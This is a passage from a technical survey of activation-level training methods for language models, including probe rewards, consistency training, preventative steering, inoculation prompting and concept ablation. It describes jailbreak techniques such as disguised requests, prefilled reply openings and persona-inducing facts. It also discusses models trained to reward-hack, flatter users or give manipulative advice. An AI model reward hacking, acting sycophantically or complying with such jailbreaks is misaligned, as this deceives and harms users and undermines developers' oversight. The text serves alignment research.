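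The probes take their readings from the frozen copy as it processes the trained model's text. The reward is therefore a function of the text alone:

reward = probe(frozen copy's activations on the text) × other scores

If developers replaced the frozen copy and its probes with any other grader that gave the same scores, training would proceed in the same way. This method is therefore output-level training, defined as training on probabilities or text, even though its reward comes from activations.

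The neuroscientist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda both distinguish this arrangement from training through a probe. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Nanda lists several ways of using a model's internals. Developers can add a probe's score w·h to the loss, where w is the probe's direction and h is the model's activations, and differentiate through it. The gradient for h then contains w, so training can push the activations directly along the probe's direction. Developers can also use the score as a reward. The algorithm then makes high-scoring responses more likely, and w never enters the gradient. If the probe reads the activations of the model being trained, the reward still depends on the model's current weights as well as its text. Running the probe on a frozen copy of the model removes the dependence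 on current weights. Researchers disagree about whether any of these uses is wise.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims, but most of the reduction depends on using probes after training as well. The trained model alone accounts for 10 percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the text as the model writes, which helps it avoid building on earlier mistakes, and about 13 come from the corrections themselves. Inserted corrections reduced false claims by 24.9 points even in the untrained model.

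### A reward model as a probe

Goodfire's arrangement resembles standard RLHF more than its description suggests. A reward model is usually a language model whose unembedding matrix developers have replaced with a single vector w. Its score for a response is

r = w · h_final + b

where h_final is the residual stream at the response's last token, after all the layers. Training on human comparisons lowers

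loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) = −log σ(w · (h_preferred − h_rejected))

The constant b cancels. If all the other weights stay frozen, training w is the same as training a linear probe to distinguish "preferred minus rejected" from "rejected minus preferred". Sinha and colleagues train their probes on the same task. Normal reward model training also adjusts the layers beneath w, which can change the activations so that the preference is easier to read from them.

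In a comment on the same article, Nanda calls such a reward model basically just a probe on the final residual stream. Byrnes argues more generally that a model with a probe that produces a number and a model with an extra output head are two descriptions of the same thing. The same applies to vocabulary outputs, because an unembedding matrix is in effect tens of thousands of linear probes.

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) applies w to earlier layers. In one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size about nine tenths of the way through the network. Because the residual stream is a sum, Nadaf can also divide the reward exactly into a contribution from each attention layer and MLP. But these contributions didn't predict how much the reward changed when Nadaf swapped a component's activations between the two responses, with rank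 correlations of −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in another. Projecting activations onto w therefore doesn't reveal which components the reward depends on, even though w is the exact vector that produces the reward.

The grader in RLHF and the grader in features as rewards both apply a learned readout to a second model's activations. They differ in which layers they use, who supplied the labels and how much of the grader the developers trained. Prasad and colleagues compare their method to reward modelling. They argue that a whole language model can fit limited preference data in many ways, some of which reward the wrong thing, while a small probe on existing features can fit it in fewer ways. Their argument concerns where the target comes from, and it would be equally relevant whether or not the method were called representation-level.

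### Taking a concept out of the reward

If a probe can supply a reward, it can also supply something to subtract from one. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use this idea to relate several methods that act at different points. They start from a known result about maximising a reward with a KL penalty of strength β:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

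They then treat the reward as a sum of terms, one for each concept that distinguishes the preferred responses. Suppose β is 1 and two equally helpful responses start out equally likely, but one is more cheerful and gets 0.5 more reward for it. After ideal training, the cheerful one is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. A developer who doesn't want to teach cheerfulness can remove that term in four ways:

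- Reward shaping subtracts a cheerfulness score, which can come from a probe or an SAE feature.
- Activation steering adds a cheerful direction while the model trains, so that cheerful responses are already likely and the weights have less to learn.
- Inoculation prompting does the same with an instruction to be cheerful, which the developer later removes.
- Data filtering drops the examples or words in which cheerfulness explains the preference.

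Only steering changes the activations of the model being trained. Reward shaping may use activations to calculate a score, and filtering may use them to choose data for an ordinary output loss. The same probe could therefore help calculate the reward, choose the steering direction or prepare the dataset.

The formula assumes that the concepts are statistically independent and that training reaches the ideal solution, so it does not show that the four methods have the same effect in practice. Bhalla and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.1 8B after altering 5% of the training data to teach traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence. The methods substantially reduced the traits, but by different amounts. Filtering individual words was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole response.

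### Is a loss in the middle of the network still a real constraint?

Classifying the main methods by the four choices gives the following picture:

| Method | Loss or reward measures | Training changes | Target comes from | Attached at use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Activations | Weights in three layers | Random vector and frozen copy | Nothing |
| Circuit breakers | Activations | LoRA additions | Frozen copy | Nothing |
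| Hidden-state distillation | Activations | Student's weights | Teacher's activations | Nothing |
| ELM | Output probabilities | LoRA in early layers | Model's own probabilities with prefixes | Nothing |
| ReFT | Output probabilities | Edit to activations | Reference answers | The edit |
| Direct hidden-state alignment | Output scores | Edit to attention heads | Preference pairs | The edit |
| Features as rewards | Text, through a frozen copy | Model's weights | Labels from Gemini | Probes, for most of the gain |
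| RLHF | Text, through a reward model | Model's weights | Human rankings | Nothing |

Despite this mixing, RMU, circuit breakers and hidden-state distillation arguably still differ from output-level training in an important way, because they specify something about the model's activations and an output loss does not. In the two-weight network, weights of 1 and 2.1 give the same output, 2.1, as weights of 1.05 and 2, so the output loss ½(y − 3)² is 0.405 for both. The hidden loss ½(h − 1.5)² is 0.125 for the first pair and 0.101 for the second. A loss on activations is therefore a real constraint, since it can distinguish between networks that have the same output loss.

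The objection depends only on what the loss measures. It does not apply to ReFT, which edits activations but has a low loss for any activations that produce the right words. It also does not apply to features as rewards, where the measured activations are the frozen copy's and the trained model's own activations can be anything that leads to high-scoring text. The objection weakens as the loss is applied closer to the output. At the last layer, if the unembedding is fixed and its token vectors span every dimension, matching the hidden vectors exactly is equivalent to matching the probabilities exactly.

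How tightly a loss on activations constrains a model depends on the target. Hidden-state distillation specifies every entry of the vectors it matches. Circuit breakers only require that harmful text no longer produce activations in roughly the original direction, and half of all possible directions fully satisfy that requirement. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.016 with the original, so nearly any large change is enough. RMU specifies an exact target vector, but that vector is chosen at random and any other random vector would work as well. None of these losses specifies how the model should reason.

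Part of the constraint can also be irrelevant to behaviour. Rotating the teacher's residual stream wouldn't change its outputs, but the basic hidden-state loss would heavily penalise a student that matched the rotated version, because it compares the vectors entry by entry.

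## Does moving the loss from outputs to activations change what is learned?

Two models with the same loss on outputs can have different losses on activations, but training on either loss might still produce the same behaviour. Testing this would require training one model on one dataset and changing only where the loss is applied. The closest experiments use consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a prompt with a misleading addition as it treats the prompt without it. In the best-tuned comparison, the two losses reduced sycophancy by similar amounts but changed the model's internals in different ways. However, one loss applied to the prompt and the other to the response, so they differed in more than their depth in the network.

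### Two losses for the same pair of prompts

In the "2 + 2" example, the plain question is the clean prompt, and the version with the remark about a math expert is the wrapped prompt. James Chua and colleagues introduced the output method in 2024 as bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). If y is the model's recorded response to the clean prompt, then

BCT loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, earlier tokens of y)

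This is the usual cross-entropy of supervised fine-tuning. Irpan and colleagues call their activation method activation consistency training (ACT):

ACT loss = average over t and l of ‖h(t, l, wrapped) − h₀(t, l, clean)‖²

Here h is the residual stream at token t and layer l, and h₀ is the same quantity in the model before training. Because h₀ never changes, training can't lower the loss by moving the clean activations towards the wrapped ones.

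The average covers only the shared final tokens, whose activations differ because attention brings in information from the remark. In early experiments, matching every token position led to divergent behaviour.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested whether matching activations could help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on wrapped prompts and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts, which imitates a model with an ACT loss of zero. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the replacement. Replacing activations at a single layer gave only 65%, so they applied the loss to every layer.

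### Sycophancy and jailbreaks

For sycophancy, the wrapped prompts contained a user's preference for a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided picking that answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Model | Before | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
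| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

ACT was ahead on three models and BCT on two, never by more than 2.5 points. Accuracy on the unmodified questions fell by at most 2.5 points with either method.

The methods differed more on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model answers it. Irpan and colleagues trained on requests that the model refused when they were plain but answered when they were disguised. They also measured how often the model answered benign requests that merely look harmful. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged over two test sets for each measure, were:

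| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT also stopped more attacks than ACT on all four Gemma models. On Gemma 3 27B, for example, the success rate of one set of attacks fell from 76.4% to 11.0% with BCT and to 56.3% with ACT. The evidence that ACT reduces helpfulness less than BCT does is weaker, because the benign test sets have only 86 and 105 prompts and the 95% intervals for the two methods overlap slightly on Gemini.

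Irpan and colleagues speculate that ACT teaches the model to detect unsafe prompts with few false alarms but many misses. A simpler possibility is that ACT has the same effect as BCT, only weaker. Some BCT runs also improved safety less and reduced helpfulness less, but the researchers selected each method's run by a combined score, so the selected runs balance safety and helpfulness differently. It would be fairer to compare ACT with a BCT run that stops the same share of attacks. ACT was also at a disadvantage on jailbreaks that add text at the end of the prompt, because they leave few shared tokens to match.

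The researchers expected ACT either to be too hard to train or to clearly beat BCT, since its loss constrains the model's computation more directly. "This expectation was wrong," they write. ACT was slightly better at best. In a shorter account of the work, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it simplifies training.

### The target can matter more than the loss

Some changes within output-level training made a bigger difference than the switch from outputs to activations. On Gemini, DPO that used the same clean answers as its preferred responses lowered sycophancy avoidance from 86.0% to 73.0%. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, lowered MMLU accuracy from 90.3% to 66.4%. BCT, which uses the same loss on the model's own answers, lowered it only to 89.1%.

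Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, show what happens when the clean behaviour is itself bad. They fine-tuned open models to misbehave in four ways and then applied ACT or BCT. The table gives the average change in misbehaviour, in percentage points, over 20 runs per cell:

| Problem | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) | −55.2 | −48.5 |
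| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Both methods improved nearly every run on reward hacking and emergent misalignment. On misleading patterns, the averages have opposite signs, but neither method improved or worsened significantly more runs than chance would predict. The rise in sycophancy seems to contradict Irpan and colleagues, but they trained ordinary models and filtered out examples where the clean behaviour was unsafe. Africa and Mani started from models that already agreed with users' mistakes, so the clean target was often sycophantic too. Both losses train the model to copy its behaviour on the clean prompt, so moving the loss from outputs to activations doesn't correct a bad target.

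### Do the two losses make the same internal changes?

Irpan and colleagues tested whether ACT and BCT change a model in the same way. While training Gemma 3 4B against sycophancy with each method, they tracked the other method's loss. BCT increased the distance between wrapped and clean activations, and ACT barely lowered the cross-entropy on the recorded responses. The two methods improved this model's behaviour about equally, but with different internal changes.

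It is harder to say that the depth of the loss caused the difference, because Irpan and colleagues measured activation distance on the shared prompt tokens and cross-entropy on the response tokens. BCT's loss applies only to the response, so training can lower it by changing how the response tokens use the remark, without constraining the activations at the question. The activations at the response tokens may have moved closer together during BCT, but this experiment didn't measure them.

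Cross-entropy is also a strict test for ACT, because a model that gives the right answer in different words still has a high loss. In the jailbreak experiments, Gemini refused more bluntly after BCT. After ACT, it gave more explanation when it refused, and it more often played along with a role-play while withholding the harmful information.

Training with both losses gave nearly the same jailbreak results as BCT alone, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from ACT. The researchers multiplied the ACT loss by 0.0001, the value that worked best for ACT by itself, and suspect that the BCT gradient was so much larger that the ACT loss had little effect.

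They also tried ACT on Gemma 2 2B while updating only the second half of the layers. Sycophancy avoidance fell from 64.0% to 60.0%, MMLU accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.0%, and the harmonic mean of the two fell from 0.612 to 0.600. They infer that the mechanisms behind sycophancy aren't confined to the later layers. The drop is small, though, and the experiment tests which layers are updated more than where the loss is applied.

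### Losses on attention and MLP activations

Gautam and colleagues added two more internal losses. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the wide vector m inside each MLP, before the down-projection:

MLPCT loss = average of 1 − cos(m wrapped, m clean)

Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares each attention head's weights on the wrapped and clean prompts. For each token, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the wrapped and clean weights. This symmetric variant of the KL divergence measures how far each distribution is from their average.

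They tested all four methods against sycophancy on five open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters, training LoRA additions to the attention matrices. They defined bias as

bias = p(suggested answer | wrapped prompt) − p(suggested answer | clean prompt)

| Method | Loss compares | Bias left, held-out questions | Bias left, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | Output probabilities | 78% | 95% |
| ACT | Residual stream | 4% | 3% |
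| MLPCT | MLP activations | 19% | 10% |
| AttCT | Attention weights | 2% | 9% |

In Gautam and colleagues' experiment, the internal losses removed most of the bias and BCT removed little. The BCT result conflicts with Irpan and colleagues' earlier study, although both teams trained Gemma 3 4B. BCT raised the model's resistance to sycophancy from 62% to 74% in the earlier study, while in Gautam and colleagues' experiment the bias on MMLU went from 0.520 to 0.524. Irpan and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and trained the attention weights themselves. Gautam and colleagues gave every method 4,000 prompts, one pass through the data and LoRA additions of rank 8, which may have been too little training for BCT. Because BCT worked in one set-up, its failure in the other doesn't establish a general limit of output losses.

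The ranking also changed with the test. On a separate benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, where 50% means no sycophancy, BCT lowered Gemma 3 27B's score from 92% to 46%, while the internal methods left it above 80%. On one set of jailbreak attacks, AttCT lowered the average success rate from 35% to 27%, while BCT and MLPCT had no benefit. But AttCT raised the success rate from 6% to 27% in Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before. The paper is inconsistent about whether the jailbreak tests included ACT.

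### Where the internal losses have little to match

In one type of attack, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's own reply. Each token in these models can attend only to earlier tokens, so the activations at the prompt are exactly the same with or without the opening. A loss that compares them starts at zero and has no gradient. Gautam and colleagues applied BCT's loss at the tokens of the opening instead. They measured how much the attack raised compliance with harmful requests:

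| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 36% |
| BCT | 0% | 0% |
| ACT | 50% | 80% |
| AttCT | 46% | 36% |

MLPCT also reached zero, but only when combined with BCT. ACT's 80% on Gemma is puzzling because a loss of exactly zero would leave the model unchanged. Some other part of the training, or noise in a test of 50 attacks, must account for it. The internal losses failed here because of the tokens they covered, since a loss on the residual stream at the reply tokens would also have had a gradient.

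In another test, Gemma 3 27B's answers were rejected for 20 turns in a row, until it began writing replies that read as distressed. On general requests, 62.4% of final replies scored as highly distressed before training. BCT reduced this to zero, while ACT, AttCT and MLPCT raised it to between 84.8% and 89.6%. Generic instruction training, included as a control, also raised it to 78.4%, so part of the increase isn't specific to losses on activations.

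Gautam and colleagues point out that the wrapped prompt was now a long conversation and the clean prompt was only its opening question, so most wrapped tokens had no clean counterpart. BCT had the further advantage that its targets specified the desired behaviour directly. They were calm replies, some of which another model had rewritten to suit the tone.

A third test used prompts containing harmless biographical facts that together suggest a persona. The researchers trained on facts about one dictator and tested on 44 figures. Before training, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on harmful personas 93% of the time. This rate fell to 0% with BCT and MLPCT, 49% with AttCT and 39% with ACT. MLPCT overcorrected on harmless figures, lowering the average alignment score of the model's answers from 90 to 60 out of 100, while BCT raised it to 100. On this test, the internal methods differed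 from each other as much as they differed from BCT.

In a plain summary of the work, Gautam, Shah and colleagues suggest using internal losses when every wrapped token has a clean counterpart, and output losses when the problem develops over the course of the response. This rule is sensible for choosing between the current methods, but it mostly reflects which tokens are available for comparison.

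Training against one problem sometimes helped with another. BCT on jailbreaks cut Gemma 3 27B's sycophancy bias to 42% of its original level and its average distress score from 4.50 to 0.81 out of 10, even though it didn't reduce jailbreaks. MLPCT on sycophancy reduced the extra compliance from attacks with a supplied opening from 52% to 34%, but it raised the distress score to 5.91. The researchers picked three strong runs for this test, so it doesn't compare the two families evenly.

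After BCT on the distress data, the same model resisted personas better when the biographical facts came before the question, and much worse when they came after it. The internal methods had little effect in the second case. The effect of this training on jailbreaks is unclear because the main text describes a change from 0.49 to 0.87 as a rise in successful attacks, while the appendix describes it as a rise in refusals.

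### Which way do the activations move?

A weight change acts on a given input like a shift in activations, so one can summarise each method by the average shift it causes. Gautam and colleagues measured this shift in Gemma 3 4B by comparing activations before and after training, at the last prompt token of 300 sycophancy questions.

In a middle layer, the shifts from the three internal methods, ACT, MLPCT and AttCT, had average cosines with each other of about 0.75 at the attention output and 0.79 at the MLP output. BCT's shift was nearly unrelated to theirs in that layer and partly opposed them in a deeper one, with cosines between −0.22 and −0.45. A control model with generic instruction training didn't share the internal methods' direction either. Training on any one of the internal losses also lowered the other two, but training with BCT didn't lower them in the same way.

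The clustering is not very surprising, because all three internal methods use the same prompts, apply their losses to the same shared tokens and train LoRA additions to the attention matrices. Their targets also depend on each other, because if a token enters an MLP with the same residual stream in both prompts, the frozen MLP computes the same activations.

The evidence for BCT's separate direction has a more serious weakness. On Gemma 3 4B, Gautam and colleagues' BCT training hardly changed sycophancy. If the analysis used the same trained models, it compared three methods that worked with one that didn't. A successful BCT run might move the activations differently. Irpan and colleagues' loss curves are better evidence on this point because both methods succeeded in their experiment.

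BCT's direction still acts through the same residual stream. The researchers added each method's shift at one layer and subtracted its effect on the stream at a later layer. This removed essentially all of the effect on the answer for all four methods. The architecture nearly guarantees this, because later layers receive information about the shift only through the stream.

In a more informative test, they copied a single activation vector at layer 26 from the ACT-trained model into the original. They used only questions that the trained model answered correctly and the original answered with the user's wrong suggestion. With the copied vector, the original answered 78% of them correctly, which shows that ACT's correction is concentrated in the stream at that point. Copying from the BCT-trained model made little difference, as one would expect if BCT hadn't taught that model to resist the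 suggestion. But layer 26 is late in the network, so the vector may already encode the answer. If so, the test shows only where the answer is stored, not how the model reached it.

### Separating depth from token position

The consistency experiments fill only two cells of a two-by-two comparison:

| | Loss on prompt tokens | Loss on response tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | Not tested | BCT |
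| Activations | ACT, MLPCT, AttCT | Not tested |

Going from BCT to ACT changes both the row and the column. It also changes how much the target specifies, since BCT gives the model one recorded token at each position, while ACT gives it thousands of numbers at every layer.

Gautam and colleagues did vary depth alone within the internal losses. They trained Gemma 3 4B with MLPCT, starting from a bias of 0.532, and changed one setting at a time:

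| MLPCT setting | Bias after training |
|---|---|
| Standard: cosine loss on all layers, training two attention matrices per layer | 0.070 |
| Loss on the last half of the layers | 0.092 |
| Loss on the last quarter | 0.108 |
| Squared distance instead of cosine | 0.164 |
| Squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1 | 0.358 |
| Training four attention matrices per layer | 0.036 |

Limiting the loss to later layers made MLPCT slightly less effective, but AttCT worked at least as well with the last quarter of the layers as with all of them. The formula for the loss mattered much more than the choice of layers. When activations are scaled to length 1, their squared distance equals 2(1 − cosine), so this loss differs from the standard cosine loss only by a constant factor. The large gap between their results therefore probably comes from the strength of the training signal rather than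 what the loss measures. A comparison of BCT and ACT that doesn't match their training strength could produce an equally misleading gap.

Distillation experiments offer cleaner comparisons, though on other tasks. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026) fixed the student, the teacher and the amount of data and varied only the loss:

| Distillation loss | MMLU | Grade-school mathematics |
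|---|---|---|
| Activations at an intermediate layer | about 28% | about 4% |
| Output probabilities | 59.9% | 65.9% |
| Both | 60.6% | 67.5% |

The activation loss may have failed when used alone because it sends no gradient to the layers after the one it covers. But *Token Distillation* (2025), which learns input embeddings for new tokens, found no significant difference between the two losses, with average scores of 64.6 for hidden states and 64.5 for outputs. In that study, the later layers came from a working model and could already turn suitable hidden states into answers. Yang and colleagues' distillation study, which applied both losses to the same response tokens, got better results with the hidden-state loss. Where the loss is applied can therefore matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on whether the rest of the network can already use the activations that training produces.

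Researchers could isolate the effect of moving the loss in consistency training by appending the same recorded response to the clean and wrapped prompts and comparing the two versions at the same response tokens. They would train one model on the KL divergence between the full output probabilities, and others on the distance between residual streams at a middle layer, a late layer or the last layer. Repeating this on the shared prompt tokens would cover the remaining combinations of loss and token position.

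All versions would need the same starting model, prompts and trainable weights. Those weights should come before the earliest layer covered by any loss, so that every loss gives them a gradient. The researchers would also need to tune each loss separately and compare runs that resist the training attacks equally well, using several random seeds. Full fine-tuning and larger models would test whether the result depends on LoRA or on small networks.

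If the models trained on activations still handled new attacks or benign requests differently from those trained on outputs, the likely cause would be the depth at which the loss is applied. If the differences appeared only when the loss moved from the response to the prompt, token position would explain them better.

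## Does it matter whether training adds a steering vector or a prompt?

Consistency training moves the loss from outputs to activations. Researchers can also keep the loss on outputs and change only where they intervene during training. Bhalla and colleagues tested two such methods, which bring out an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. Preventative steering does this with a steering vector, and inoculation prompting does it with an instruction. Developers remove the vector or instruction after fine-tuning and hope that the model has learned the rest of the data without the trait.

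### Why bringing out a trait might stop a model from learning it

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers to maths questions, written in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When they began each training example with "You always speak in Spanish" and left this instruction out at test time, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

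If so, instructions that bring out a trait more strongly should also prevent it better. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between the two effects in four of five cases. In the fifth, the model hadn't learned to follow instructions, and no prompt brought out the behaviour.

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced preventative steering in 2025. Their persona vector v is the usual difference between average activations, taken here between answers under an instruction to show the trait and answers under a neutral or opposite one. During fine-tuning, the residual stream at one layer becomes

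h + εv

where ε sets the strength. The two-weight network shows what this can do. Starting from w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, with a target of 3, suppose that training adds a constant to h and then takes one step of size 0.1:

| Added to h in training | Loss | Gradient for h | Output after the step, with nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2 | −4 | 2.94 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 2.52 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.9 |

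Adding 0.5 already produces the target, so training doesn't change the weights. Adding 1.5 overshoots, so training pushes the network's own output below its original value of 2. Subtracting 0.5 makes the network learn more than it otherwise would. This may be why Drake and Eberstadt saw more misalignment when they steered a model away from a misaligned persona during training.

### The "evil" experiment

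*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 7B. The training data were conversations in which the assistant gives malicious advice. In one, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives. The assistant recommends gaslighting and isolating the person in the heavy version of the data, and subtler manipulation in the medium version.

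Every run trained LoRA adapters with the usual cross-entropy loss. For steering, the researchers added the persona vector at layer 20 of 28. For prompting, they preceded each example with an instruction to be cruel or malicious, chosen at random from three. The trained models then answered without the vector or the instructions, and another language model scored their answers for evil from 0 to 100.

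Either method can look better if researchers apply it more strongly, so Grant and colleagues compared the two at strengths with similar side effects. To measure those, they rewrote the heavy data in capital letters, a harmless habit that a selective defence should let the model learn. Without a defence, 99.4% of the letters in the model's answers were capitals. The figure was 54.8% with three prompts and 50.8% with the closest steering strength, ε = 2. Stronger settings, such as a single fixed prompt or ε = 9, nearly eliminated the evil answers but also blocked most of the capitals.

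At the matched strengths, the evil scores were:

| Starting model and training data | No defence | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, medium data | 34.3 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Original model, heavy data | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Already evil model, heavy data | 91.4 | 30.4 | 90.7 |

The methods prevented the trait about equally well, but only steering removed it from a model that already had it. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the score in the last row by 61.0 and prompting lowered it by 0.7.

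Using three prompts explains only part of this gap. On heavy data, the original model scored 1.7 after training with one fixed prompt and 75.7 after training with ten varied ones, so consistent wording matters a lot for prevention. But training the already evil model with one to ten prompts never lowered its score by more than 1.6 points. When the existing trait was milder, single prompts did help, lowering the score by 4.8 points more than undefended training, while steering lowered it by 28.2.

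Both defences work partly by giving the model a cue, so that it learns to be evil only when the cue is present. Changing the system prompt at test time lowered the steered model's score from 33.3 to 4.8 and the prompted model's from 31.6 to 1.2, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. But cues don't seem to be the whole explanation. If they were, an unrelated cue should work too, but models trained with a random vector or random sentences kept 97–98% of the undefended score.

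### The gradient along the trait direction

To see how the methods changed the training signal, Grant and colleagues measured

C = average over tokens of cos(−∂ℓ/∂h, v)

at layer 20 before any training. A positive C means that training pushes the activations towards the trait, and a negative C means that it pushes them away. C was 0.0122 with no defence, 0.0023 with the evil prompts and −0.0214 with steering. Prompting nearly cancelled the push, and steering reversed it. The values are small partly because v is only one direction among thousands.

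The researchers then tested whether this component matters. At every layer and token, they forced it to point away from the trait, forced it to point towards the trait, or removed it. The evil scores after one pass through the heavy data were:

| Gradient along the trait direction | No defence | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| Forced away from the trait | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
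| Forced towards the trait | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

Forcing the sign decided the outcome in every column, and produced a score of 97.7 even after training on harmless data. Forcing the sign along a random direction made little difference. But pushing towards the trait made many answers incoherent, and forcing either sign for more than one pass made the model collapse.

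The last row is why Grant and colleagues call the gradient shift one effect among several. An undefended model learned the trait almost as well with the component removed, so it must be able to learn through other directions. Similarly, Nadaf found that blocking weight updates along the persona directions left misalignment unchanged. Removing the component only weakened steering and had no effect on prompting. Grant and colleagues estimate that less than 8% of steering's total change to the gradient, measured by squared size, lies along the trait direction.

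### Opposite effects on the loss

If a defence works by making the data less surprising, it should lower the loss on that data. The evil prompts lowered the average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83. Steering at ε = 2 raised it to 3.97, about as much as a random vector of the same length. Weaker steering lowered the loss, which was lowest at ε = 0.75, but the defence kept improving as ε increased further, with the evil score falling from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 2.8 at ε = 9.

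The chain rule connects these results to the gradient. Because steering adds εv at every token,

dℓ/dε = sum over tokens of (∂ℓ/∂h) · v

The loss therefore reaches its minimum where the total push along v changes sign. Beyond that point, the vector adds more of the trait than the data contains, and training compensates by moving the model's own activations away from the trait. After training, the steered model's activations were further from the trait than the original model's, while the prompted model's had moved slightly towards it.

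This also suggests why prompting does little to reduce an existing trait. A model that is already evil assigns high probability to evil text, so a prompt can lower the loss only slightly. Steering can still push the model further toward evil than the text is.

### Six traits and four models

Grant and colleagues repeated the comparison with five more traits on the same model and with the evil data on three other models. The last two columns show how far each defence moved C:

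| Trait and model | No defence | Steering | Prompting | Shift, steering | Shift, prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.6 | 32.8 | 31.6 | −0.034 | −0.010 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 94.2 | 37.1 | 17.8 | −0.022 | −0.006 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 99.3 | 86.0 | 60.7 | −0.053 | −0.003 |
| Optimism, Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7 | 67.5 | 78.5 | −0.039 | −0.012 |
| Pirate speech, Qwen2.5 7B | 87.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.075 | −0.038 |
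| Capital letters, Qwen2.5 7B | 97.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.029 | −0.012 |
| Evil, Qwen2.5 14B | 92.6 | 62.5 | 64.1 | −0.036 | −0.009 |
| Evil, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.9 | 55.8 | 0.9 | −0.068 | −0.010 |
| Evil, Qwen3 4B | 90.4 | 42.2 | 2.2 | −0.042 | −0.012 |

Steering made C negative in all nine settings and always moved it further than prompting did. But the size of the shift doesn't predict the strength of the defence. On Llama, steering moved C about seven times as far as prompting did, but the score was still 55.8, compared with 0.9 for prompting. For hallucination, steering produced one of the largest shifts but one of the weakest defences. In another test, with a model learning to answer in Spanish, steering left C almost unchanged but blocked the trait completely.

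The scores are not a reliable ranking of the two methods. The matching procedure didn't work for optimism, pirate speech or capital letters, so those rows use the default strengths. In other rows, the match was sometimes loose. Llama, for example, learned 97% of the capitals with steering and 83% with prompting, so prompting was the stronger setting.

### Deleting a concept during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, intervenes on activations in the opposite way. Instead of supplying the trait, it deletes the directions that represent it. If the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length 1, each activation vector becomes

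h − VVᵀh

throughout training, and the gradient loses the same component. The loss is again the ordinary one on outputs.

Nadaf's deletion of the persona directions, which eliminated misaligned answers, is an experiment of this kind. Those directions overlap with one associated with the model's normal assistant character, so the deletion might have worked by disrupting that character. Nadaf repeated it after removing the overlap and again got no misaligned answers. The average alignment score was 92.4 out of 100, compared with 34.0 for the model trained without deletion. Restricting the weights was much less effective. When Nadaf stopped training from writing along the directions where misaligned models' weight changes were concentrated, misaligned answers fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

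*BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocks selected SAE features during fine-tuning. This suppressed emergent misalignment for one pass through the data, but the misalignment could return with more training. When it did, replacing the blocked layer's activations with the original model's during generation removed it again, so it had probably returned through other directions in the same layer.

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan et al., 2026) compared CAFT with steering and prompting on nine tasks, each pairing a trait the model should learn with one it shouldn't. On average, steering and prompting offered better trade-offs between the two traits than CAFT, though the uncertainty was large. In three of the tasks, prompts couldn't bring out the unwanted trait before training, in one case because the trait was a cipher the model didn't yet know. On these three tasks, prompting was among the weakest methods,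 CAFT was slightly better, and steering worked well on two.

Grant and colleagues' results complicate the idea that a prompt must first bring out the trait. Qwen3 4B gave no evil answers in 1,000 attempts under evil instructions, yet training with a single evil prompt lowered its score from 90.4 to 2.2. Steering was harder to set up because there were no evil answers to average, so the researchers had to build the vector from Qwen's activations on another model's text.

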